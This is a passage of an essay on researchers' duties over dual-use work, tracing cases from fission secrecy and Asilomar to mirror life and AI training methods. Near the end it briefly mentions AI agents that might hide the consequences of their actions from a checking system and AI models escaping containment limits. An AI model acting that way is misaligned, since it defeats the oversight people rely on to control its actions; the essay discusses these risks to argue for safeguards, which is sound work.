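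In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission. Other scientists, from as far away as Britain, protested the publication.

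Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile been writing to the editors of American journals, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would decide whether to withhold them. He expected the papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the scientists who discovered plutonium at the end of 1940 sent letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details didn't appear until after the war.

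German physicists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that secrecy made a difference, but the secrecy worked only because the Germans made a mistake. One of them, Wilhelm Hanle, realised in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad result, and the army apparently decided that purer carbon would cost too much. Germany also spent far less than the United States, so a better moderator might not have brought it much closer to a bomb.

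The Soviet Union also overlooked carbon at first. But withholding research can reveal that it is important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Soviet spies then supplied much of what the journals had left out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

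Nobody could have concealed fission for long, and the Berkeley paper shows how easily someone could stumble on a result that others were hiding. Physicists did keep a few important results from their enemies for a few years, which mattered in wartime. They did not prevent the atomic bomb, and several of them went on to build it.

### Wiener's refusal

Soon after the war, an engineer working on guided missiles, at Boeing according to Triclot, asked Norbert Wiener for a paper Wiener had written for a government committee. Wiener refused, and published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information isn't necessarily innocent, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He didn't expect to publish anything more that might "do damage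 in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

Wiener knew that his refusal wouldn't keep the paper from Boeing. The government owned it and could hand it over, so he called his protest *pro forma*. He was glad that the paper was hard to get only because this gave him a chance to raise the issue, and he hoped other scientists would think about what they would do in his place. In *Pure Science*, an article for a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and admitted that critics with lower moral standards were more logically consistent. The missiles were still built. In *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002), who was chief scientist of the US Air Force for part of the period from 1950 to 1955, remembers those years as a time of "hard pushes on guided missiles and nuclear weapons".

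Wiener kept to his decision. Strand reports in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that he cancelled a talk at a symposium on computing because the military was paying for it. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* reports that in 1949 he also refused to teach automation to General Electric's engineers, because he thought it would put people out of work. According to The New York Review of Books, he spent much of his time educating the public instead.

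Norbert Wiener refused to help with a particular use of his methods that he thought was wrong, but he still published *Cybernetics* in 1948. The book described general principles of control and communication that were as useful for missiles as for artificial limbs. In a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that such developments belonged to the age, and that scientists who tried to suppress them would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. So for general-purpose methods, he accepted the excuse that others would do the work anyway. His refusal didn't depend on believing that he could prevent the use he objected to.

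### Redmon leaves computer vision

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture quickly enough to work on live video. Many programmers used it because it was fast, free and well documented. By 2018 he was uneasy about how it might be used. Clark (2018), in *ImportAI 88*, quotes the paper on the third version, which asks what people will do with such detectors. It says sarcastically that Google and Facebook would never use them to harvest personal information, and that the military, the other big funder of the research, had never done anything horrible with new technology.

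In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He made the announcement in an online discussion of a conference's new rule that authors should describe the broader impact of their work. He said he had loved the research, but that the military uses and the threat to privacy "eventually became impossible to ignore" (quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

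Other researchers released a fourth version about two months later. It was twice as fast as a leading rival and about as accurate, according to Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020), which reported the news as a relief to the field. By June a different developer had released another version, as Clark (2020) describes in *Import AI 201*. The encyclopedia article *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to the twelfth by 2025.

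Replacements rarely arrive so quickly and so publicly. Two months is hardly long enough to develop a better detector from scratch, so the people who made the fourth version had probably started before Redmon left. He had also given the earlier versions away, so anyone could keep using them in a drone or a police camera. Had he stayed, he might have made later versions better or sooner than his successors did, but it is hard to believe his absence protected anyone.

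Some researchers thought the field needed people with scruples and criticised Redmon for leaving. A consequentialist would give similar advice to George, the chemist who could take a weapons job to keep out someone keener. But Redmon said he quit because he could no longer ignore what his work was doing, not that he was trying to stop the military from getting object detection. His reason for quitting holds even if somebody else takes over the next day.

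### Mirror life

Biologists have had more success by stopping together. Nobody has made mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in every known living thing. If somebody made mirror bacteria and they escaped, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not either.

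Kate Adamala and John Glass, two American biologists, began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018, hoping, among other things, to make drugs that the body wouldn't break down. They explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly mirror bacteria might be. In December 2024 they and 36 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

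Two of the 38 wrote the following year in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement. In July 2026, Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported no known group working on it, although the EU, the US and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which the research organisation RAND published in November 2026, says that scientists might be able to create it in the next 10 to 30 years.

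Giving up work on mirror life was fairly easy for these biologists. Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories were interested, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making anything that reproduces, so scientists can avoid most of the danger and still get most of the benefits.

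Scientists don't all agree about mirror life. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told Science Focus that there isn't strong evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems, and that drug-resistant germs are likely to be a bigger threat. Biologists also disagree about which intermediate steps to avoid, many of which are useful for other purposes. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

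The scientists have so far held back from something they couldn't have done yet anyway. The real test will come when a small team could build a mirror bacterium in a few years, because one willing team would be enough. The article in Think Global Health acknowledges that self-restraint won't suffice, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders will lead to stronger action by governments. Even so, the case counts against the view that whatever can be done will be done as soon as possible. In 2019 it would have been reasonable to say that if one group didn't try to build mirror life, another would, but by 2024 the groups best placed to try had persuaded each other not to.

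### The pause of 1974

The 2025 statement came from a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where biologists had debated a temporary pause fifty years earlier. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to join DNA from different species to make what biologists call recombinant DNA. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people in the laboratory, since the usual laboratory bacterium also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he postponed the experiments.

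Other biologists soon put foreign genes into bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking for a temporary ban on two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the dangers. One involved genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer (*Trust in Science*). Many scientists protested. At an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale had argued that precautions would slow down cancer research and that it "behooves us to accept some risk" (quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, though presumably nobody checked every laboratory.

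About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger. For the riskier experiments, scientists had to use airlocks and protective clothing, or bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made these rules law, but the institutes paid for most of the research and could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules.

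Within a few years, biologists had learned that the dangers were minimal. The pause probably didn't prevent a disaster, and it slightly delayed a valuable technology, but it showed that a whole field can stop when asked. The biologists had an easier task than Szilard, because pausing for months until a meeting is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a subject, and nobody had to trust a rival for long.

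Berg himself doubted in a 2008 essay that anyone could repeat the Asilomar conference, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes. He also warned in the essay that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, a year after the conference.

### When restraint works

Holding a method back seems to have been easier when few groups could do the work, others could see whether those groups were doing it, the groups agreed about the danger, little money was at stake, and they acted early.

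| Case | Few capable groups | Visible work | Agreement about the danger | Little money at stake | Early action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, spring 1939 | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | No | Failed |
| Fission in the US, summer 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some results | Held until after the war |
| Guided missiles, 1947 | No | No | No | No | No | No visible effect |
| Object detection, 2020 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Others took over in two months |
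| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Mostly | Enough | Mostly | Yes | Field paused, then resumed |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Has held so far |

The two attempts to keep fission secret are the most informative pair to compare, because they involved many of the same people and were only a year apart. The biggest change was in how people saw the danger. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The second attempt also needed only Americans to agree, since British and French scientists had stopped publishing when the war began.

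The number of groups matters because an agreement to hold a method back can fail if a single group refuses. If each of *n* groups independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^*n*.

| Groups able to do the work | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

Groups influence each other's decisions about whether to hold a method back. Adamala and Glass made it easier for others to stop, while Joliot's refusal to withhold results convinced Pegram that secrecy was hopeless.

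Being able to see whether others are complying matters most when someone has a reason to cheat. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. The Soviet Union joined it and kept developing biological weapons in secret.

Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. The record is also incomplete, because it can't include a dangerous idea that one scientist kept entirely secret and nobody else has had since. Leonardo da Vinci wrote that he kept his method for building submarines to himself because of "the evil nature of men", and historians know this only because his notebooks survived.

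### Why AI methods are harder to hold back

General-purpose AI methods do not meet most of these conditions. Thousands of people can invent one, and they need much less equipment than Joliot, whose experiment required a powerful radioactive source. The 2017 team trained its larger transformer on one machine. Nobody outside a laboratory can tell whether a researcher is testing a new training method or an old one.

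These methods are also easy to describe. A competent programmer who understands backpropagation can write a working version in an afternoon. By contrast, people who knew that a chain reaction was possible still needed years and enormous factories to make the material for a bomb. Sometimes rivals need only a rumour that a method works, because they then know what to try. Keeping such a method secret for long would mean hiding its results as well as its details, and people usually publish to show off the results.

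Because the methods have so many uses, it is hard to draw a line between what to keep and what to give up. Biologists can make mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria, but nobody can publish a version of backpropagation that can train networks to read X-rays and cannot train them to recognise faces. A researcher who held the method back would also withhold its medical uses, and would have to persuade colleagues who wanted those uses to go without them, as well as companies that expect to make billions, which would be even harder to persuade.

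The main difficulty in holding a method back is timing. Backpropagation would have been easiest to suppress in the early 1970s, when Linnainmaa and Werbos were almost the only people working with it, but neither had any reason to do so. It looked no more dangerous then than a large part of applied mathematics, which would have had to be suppressed by the same standard. By the time people could see the danger, the method was in textbooks. Szilard complained that action seems premature until it is too late, and for a general-purpose method there may be no time when the danger is clear and the method can still be held back.

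Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams couldn't have kept backpropagation from the world in 1986 unless Parker and LeCun, who had developed it independently, also agreed to withhold it. None of them had any reason to make such an agreement.

A particular result is easier to withhold than a whole method. Szilard could not keep the chain reaction secret, but he did manage to suppress one measurement, because the people who had made it worked together at Columbia, where Pegram could persuade even a reluctant Fermi not to publish. Similarly, someone who finds a cheap way to make an existing model better at designing weapons could gain months or years by keeping quiet. AI systems that do research may shorten that time.

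Restraint also looks more promising at the most expensive stage of AI development. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, the huge data centres required are hard to hide, and many of the companies' leaders say that the technology is dangerous. The companies' position is closer to that of the biologists in 1974 than to Redmon's. But they also have far more money at stake than any of the scientists who managed to stop, and each of them can say that the others would carry on.

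## What do researchers owe today?

Researchers who can't prevent a general-purpose method from becoming available may still have less drastic duties. Writers on dual-use research, which people can use for both good and harm, have proposed duties ranging from spending half an hour thinking about misuse to giving up a line of work. These duties are forward-looking, so they can apply to someone who has done nothing wrong.

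Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, weighs four possible duties: stopping research, studying its possible misuse, informing the authorities and not publishing. In his example, a scientist publishes an article explaining how to make a bacterium more dangerous, and attackers follow it. Ehni compares the scientist to someone who mentions where to find a pile of stones and adds that stones can go through windows. The remark may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and the speaker should have known that. Ehni considers this a low degree of responsibility, but he thinks even that could justify strict duties when people might die.

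He calls all four "imperfect duties", Kant's term for duties, such as helping others, that leave people to judge when to act and how much to do. Nobody has to help everyone, but a person who never helps anyone has failed in that duty. Similarly, a researcher doesn't have to study the possible misuses of every result, but shouldn't go a whole career without studying any.

### Thinking about uses

The least demanding duty is to think about what people might do with a result. Heather Douglas, who replied to Bridgman, considers it negligent not to think about plausible side effects. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, argues for the duty by comparing scientific knowledge to other tools with good and bad uses. A company that sells cleaning chemicals, for example, should consider whether its customers are making illegal drugs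 with them. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* instead bases the duty on human rights, arguing that people are entitled to scientific progress and to scientists who use their freedom responsibly.

Thinking about misuse takes time. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), a report on a survey of researchers, takes the view that researchers have a responsibility to learn how to avoid misuse, but acknowledges that full-time academics are privileged to have time for this. Thomas Douglas suggests saving time with rules of thumb and a specialist agency that scientists could consult.

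Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and a thorough assessment takes 40 hours. Assessing every paper would take 400,000 hours. If researchers instead spent half an hour checking each paper for a clear and severe danger, then thoroughly assessed 1% of them, the total would be 5,000 + 4,000 = 9,000 hours, or about 2% as much. But half an hour's thought about backpropagation in 1986 would probably have revealed nothing alarming. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that precautions have to start early in the research because AI is difficult to govern. However, that is also when researchers know least about how people will use their work.

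The strongest argument for letting researchers pursue the truth without judging how their work will be used is that a public body could judge this better. Thomas Douglas replies that this excuses researchers only if the public body actually does so. When he was writing, ethics committees generally had no instructions to consider misuse of the results, and most funders didn't consider it either. He adds that even in an ideal system, researchers should at least briefly check the few projects with a clear and severe risk, since this would take little effort and might prevent something terrible.

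Researchers may also misjudge their own work. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that scientists are likely to weigh risks and benefits wrongly because of biases and gaps in their knowledge, and that they should share the assessment with people who can be more objective. Some of the academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* seemed to confuse responsibility with legal liability. Nobody had suggested making them liable, and researchers who fear being sued will be less willing to look for problems.

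### Saying what a method can do

Researchers might also owe the public an account of what they have found. Dent (2018) argues for this duty in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* because the people who buy AI systems usually can't assess them. One system learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they had asthma. The records were accurate, but patients with asthma died less often because hospitals put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the system to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Dent thinks researchers should explain such limits to whoever will rely on their work.

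The inventor of a general-purpose method can say what it does, how it fails and how much cheaper it makes training, though they can't list all its uses. University researchers lose little by disclosing this, but researchers in a company may be telling competitors something valuable. Dent concedes that commercial researchers can't always speak openly even to clients.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to write a statement about the broader impact of their work. Researchers were debating this rule when Redmon announced he had given up computer vision. Authors could say that the requirement didn't apply to them, which must have been tempting for anyone with a very general method.

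Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 300 of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements varied in how specific and certain they were, and covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Both studies examined what people wrote, so they can't show whether writing it changed anyone's research.

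In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible harm to society. Reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review. Under the guidance for a later version of the checklist, authors should mention a harmful use if their work leads directly to it, such as faked pictures from a better image generator, but they needn't point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people produce fakes faster.

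This exemption is sensible, because thousands of papers would otherwise contain the same useless sentence. But it also covers backpropagation and nearly every other general-purpose method. The conference could ask researchers who submit such papers a question they can answer, such as whether the method's advantage grows as networks get larger.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, before researchers receive their funding. It began with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and say what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the plan with them, and the university releases the grant only when they have completed the process. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who ran the scheme, evaluated its first year in *Ethics and society review*. All the researchers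 who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%.

These results are encouraging but come from what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, whom to involve in the research, dual use, and whether the data represented everyone. These concerns are much easier to discuss for a project with a definite application than for a new training method, whose inventor may not know what the result will be when applying for the grant.

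### Choosing what to study and publish

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, goes further and argues that scientists sometimes have a duty not to investigate something, or at least not to publish it. He rejects what he calls the "eventual" fallacy: the argument that somebody will discover everything in the end, so scientists may investigate anything now. He proposes that research into something very dangerous is justified only if:

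L + P > R

Koepsell scores three things out of about 100: the likelihood (L) that somebody else will independently discover and use something, the potential benefit (P) of investigating it now, and the risk (R). His examples include ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, and smallpox, which survived its eradication only in stocks that the United States and the Soviet Union kept for research.

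| Research | L | P | L + P | R | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-nine (Koepsell's scores) | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100 | No |
| Smallpox today (Koepsell's scores) | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 | No |
| A weapon that rivals will almost certainly build, with no possible defence (invented scores) | 95 | 0 | 95 | 90 | Yes |

The invented case shows that the formula brings back the replacement excuse. Research that would protect nobody becomes permissible just because somebody else would probably do it. A rival's likely success is a reason to start work only if starting now would help protect people from that rival, so it would make more sense to multiply L by P than to add them. Koepsell calls his calculation crude, and he is more persuasive about smallpox. Scientists argued for keeping the virus to study it, and the surviving stocks then became the main reason to study it.

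Nobody can put numbers on the benefits and harms of a general-purpose method. The doctrine of double effect, which *Gain-of-Function Research* summarises, runs into the same difficulty. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the person doesn't intend the bad effect, the good doesn't come about through the bad, and the good outweighs the bad. Inventors usually meet the first three conditions easily, so whether the doctrine permits their work depends on the fourth, which they can't assess.

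*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language research, cites researchers who think that halting whole directions of machine learning is infeasible because the methods are so general. It also cites others who would ban misuse and leave the research alone. This is the best objection to a duty of restraint, and it mostly succeeds for general-purpose methods but is weaker for narrow projects. A doctoral student who can choose between recognising faces in drone footage and detecting cloned voices has a fairly good idea of who will want each, and choosing the detector at the start of a career is much easier than changing direction later.

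Even when a method should be public, particular details may not need to be. *Managing Dual Use Research of Concern* lists questions people ask before restricting a result, including whether others could get the information elsewhere, what they would need to turn it into a harmful application, and what benefits would be lost. A fraudster may need only a computer to use a new training method, while someone who wants to build one of the most powerful models with it needs a data centre. Withholding the paper might delay the fraudster but would do little to stop a large company that could work out the method itself.

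### Do biology's criteria fit an algorithm?

Much of the dual-use literature is about germs. Frida Kuhlau, a bioethicist at Uppsala University, and her colleagues proposed five criteria for deciding which harms life scientists have a duty to prevent. Her thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, concludes from them that it is reasonable to expect scientists to consider the negative implications of their work and to report worrying activities.

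An Australian experiment with mousepox shows how the criteria work. Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012), in *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences*, explain that the scientists wanted to make crop-destroying mice infertile. They inserted a gene into the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. Somebody might have been able to modify smallpox in the same way.

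| The harm must be | Mousepox | A cheaper way to train any neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Within scientists' professional responsibility | Yes, since they made the virus | Partly, since deployers decide what to train |
| Within their ability to prevent | Partly, by withholding the details | Partly before publication, hardly at all afterwards |
| Reasonably foreseeable | Yes, once the vaccinated mice died | In outline |
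| Greater than the benefits | Arguably | Unknown |
| Not more easily achieved by other means | Doubtful, since existing germs can also kill | Depends on how close rivals are |

The criteria can help an inventor decide whether to take a particular precaution against a particular harm, but not whether to publish a general-purpose method, because nobody knows whether the method's total harm will be greater than its benefits. If the inventor of a speech method can foresee voice-cloning fraud and could build a detector in a month, the inventor needs to weigh only the fraud the detector would prevent against a month's work. The inventor can estimate that without knowing whether the method as a whole will make the world better.

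An influential American report from 2003 listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve special care. They include making a vaccine ineffective, helping a germ spread more easily and helping it evade diagnostic tests. A similar list for AI might include removing a model's safeguards or making it better at breaking into computers. A cheaper training method would fit none of the entries but could make all of them easier. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) suggests reserving the term "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. It is usually too late to withhold a training method by the time anyone can demonstrate that potential.

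A second American report, from 2006, covered how developments in several fields combine to create new threats. That approach fits neural networks better, since no single paper produced ChatGPT. But it is a poor guide for individual researchers, who can't easily decide what to do about the combined effect of everyone's work.

### Building safeguards

Researchers who can't withhold a method may be able to make it safer. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* analysed eight documents on how biologists should behave. The rules it draws from them include modifying research to reduce risks, reporting risks and protecting sensitive data. Inventors who can't make a general-purpose method harmless can still develop tests, detectors and other protective technologies.

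Bengio has gone furthest in this direction. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. Its main project is Scientist AI, which he and colleagues described earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A Scientist AI would be designed to explain the world and answer questions about it, giving probabilities, without having goals of its own. Most AI companies are instead building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world.

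LawZero also wants to use such a system to check agents' actions. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's backup files. The company has set a limit of 1% on the chance of serious harm, the Scientist AI estimates 30%, and the software blocks the action. This would work only if the estimates were reliable for agents that may be very good at hiding the consequences of their actions. Companies would also have to accept slower agents, which they may not want to unless customers or governments insist.

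Few researchers can do what Bengio did. He was already famous and didn't have to worry about his next job, whereas a young researcher who spends three years on a safety tool may publish less than others. The best objection to building safeguards is that they can make a dangerous product easier to sell, as critics said about RLHF, but this applies to some safeguards more than others. A bank can use a voice-clone detector without helping anyone make better clones, while a technique that makes agents more obedient will also make more people want to buy them. Researchers who want to reduce risk have some reason to prefer the detector.

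### Warning

The Australian biologists published their mousepox result partly to warn people. Ehni thinks scientists should also tell public authorities about serious dangers, because officials can't regulate what they don't know about. But a public warning can reach attackers, and it can be wrong. It is also usually less effective when the person giving it can say only that something bad might happen.

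In 2024 a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements prevented people in their position from speaking about risks, and asked companies not to punish those who did. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it. Employees often know things outsiders don't, so their warnings can be unusually valuable, but speaking up may put their jobs and shares at risk.

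Hinton left Google at 75 and has mostly campaigned since. He puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said this estimate had no scientific basis and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton answered that the risk was serious and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is too simple, because some people would take that bus if it were their only way to reach a hospital. But Huang is not neutral, since his company sells chips for AI.

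Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists long after 2021. He knew how well neural networks could read images but not enough about what radiologists do all day. This supports the view that inventors have no special standing to judge how people will use their methods, since inventing backpropagation doesn't make anyone an expert on hospitals, wars or elections. LeCun knows about as much about neural networks as Hinton does and thinks Hinton's fears are ridiculous, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't settle the question.

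The argument limits what inventors should claim, but they don't have to keep quiet. They know a good deal about what a system can do and how it might fail, and they can speak about the rest as well-informed citizens. People will listen to them more than to others, so they have a particular reason to say which parts of a warning come from evidence and which are guesses.

In October 2026, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack into computers, and to record when containment fails. The letter mostly stays within their expertise, because computer scientists can judge better than most people whether a model has escaped its limits. But they have no comparable advantage in deciding how much power an international body should have, so governments shouldn't adopt the proposal just because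 eminent people signed it.

### Stopping

In 2005, science academies in more than 60 countries endorsed the principle that scientists should refuse to do research that has only harmful consequences, as *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts. That principle rules out almost no research, because even a nuclear bomb could be used to dig a canal, as Koepsell points out, and general-purpose methods always have good uses.

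Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) makes the more useful proposal that greater risks should justify stronger restrictions. Under this approach, researchers may have to stop a project long before it becomes purely harmful, for instance if it makes an existing model much better at designing pathogens and they know of no safeguard that works. Stopping could mean losing years of work and whatever good the project would have done.

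The best objection to quitting is that others will carry on the work. One person's resignation may change nothing, as Redmon found. But the biologists who gave up mirror life show that researchers can sometimes persuade each other to stop. A researcher who believes a project is too dangerous therefore has reason to talk to the other groups before leaving, and may still have to leave if they refuse to stop.

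The duty to stop will seldom apply to the inventor of an ordinary training method, because the harm is too uncertain, the benefits are too large, and rivals are too close to finding the same method. But someone who thinks AI as a whole is likely to be catastrophic should at least stop making it more powerful, unless they have good evidence that their own participation makes it safer.

### Do inventors owe more than other experts?

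Bengio and Hinton may have been blameless when they helped develop neural networks, yet both now act as if they had something to put right. As with Galston, most of their reasons to help would apply equally to anyone with the same knowledge and influence, because the people at risk gain the same protection whoever provides it.

Having helped to cause a problem can still add to those reasons, as Van de Poel and Sand suggest. If only one of two equally capable researchers is going to give up a year to make a method safer, it is fair to ask its inventor first. Benefiting from the method is another reason, and sometimes a better one. Hinton made money by selling a company to Google, so he can afford to give up more than someone who earned nothing from neural networks. Linnainmaa has no special influence over AI companies and made no fortune from them, so it would be strange to demand that he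 campaign against them.

Repair usually means compensating the people one has harmed. Inventors of general-purpose methods don't know who those people are and couldn't pay them all. They can instead offer knowledge, attention and sometimes money for safety research. Their obligation is closer to a strong reason to help than to a debt, since nobody could say when they had done enough.

### Who makes the decisions?

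One objection to all these duties is that they burden individuals while funders and companies decide what happens. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* acknowledges that scientists already have too much to do, get little training in how their work affects society, and have incentives to ignore anything that delays publication. A student who refuses to work on surveillance may lose their place in a laboratory, which then gives the project to another student, whereas a funder that requires safeguards can change every project it pays for.

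Many of the writers who propose these duties agree that scientists can't carry them alone. Kuhlau told Uppsala University that scientists need their organisations' support and structures for sharing responsibility. Ehni thinks the burden is far too heavy for one person and wants a joint authority of scientists and government officials, partly because scientists don't know enough about security threats. *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that it isn't enough for the profession to govern itself.

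The objection is correct about who has the most power, but institutions depend on what researchers tell them. A funder can't ask for a safeguard against a danger that only the applicant has noticed. It would be reasonable to expect researchers to notice and report dangers, and funders and companies to do most of the expensive work that follows. These institutions should also protect people who report something inconvenient. If they don't, researchers have a good excuse for doing less, but they can still do the things that take little effort or risk.

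### Universities, frontier laboratories and AI systems

Most university researchers with a new training method need only think briefly about misuse, describe the method's limits honestly and ask for advice if the results look unusually powerful. Their duties grow with the evidence that the method is powerful. If its advantage is large and still growing in the biggest test, the researcher should contact people who know about misuse before publishing.

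A researcher at a leading AI company may know that the company will use a successful method in its next model within weeks. They can't claim that the uses are remote, because their own employer will deploy the method. They can ask what the model is for, whether colleagues have tested the method at full scale, and who can delay the release if the tests go badly. If the company forbids them to publish, they owe an explanation of the method mainly to its safety staff and anyone else who checks its models. The researcher may also have to warn people outside the company if managers ignore a serious danger.

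Such a researcher is also easy to replace, perhaps with someone in the same office. Glover would point out, though, that a resignation can influence colleagues even if the work continues. Asking to delay a release for two weeks of tests may achieve more than resigning and is less of a sacrifice, so it makes sense to try that first.

When an AI system makes the discovery, people still choose the problem, start the run, read the result and decide whether to use it, though there may be no human inventor in the usual sense. They need to do much of their thinking before the run starts, because the result may arrive in a few days along with a hundred others. A company could decide in advance that any method that cuts the cost of training by more than half goes to a review team before anyone adds it to a product. Managers have to create that rule and pay for the team, but a researcher can refuse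 to start a run if there is no such review.

AI systems might also make it much faster to assess possible uses, so lack of time would become a weaker excuse. A system that invented a method could list ways to misuse it in minutes, but it might miss the same dangers it missed when inventing the method. People should therefore check the assessment independently, perhaps with a different system, and shouldn't deploy a method they can't test well enough to know roughly what it does. If rivals' systems are likely to find the same method within months, keeping it secret may not prevent much harm for long, but the company can use those months to build and share a safeguard.
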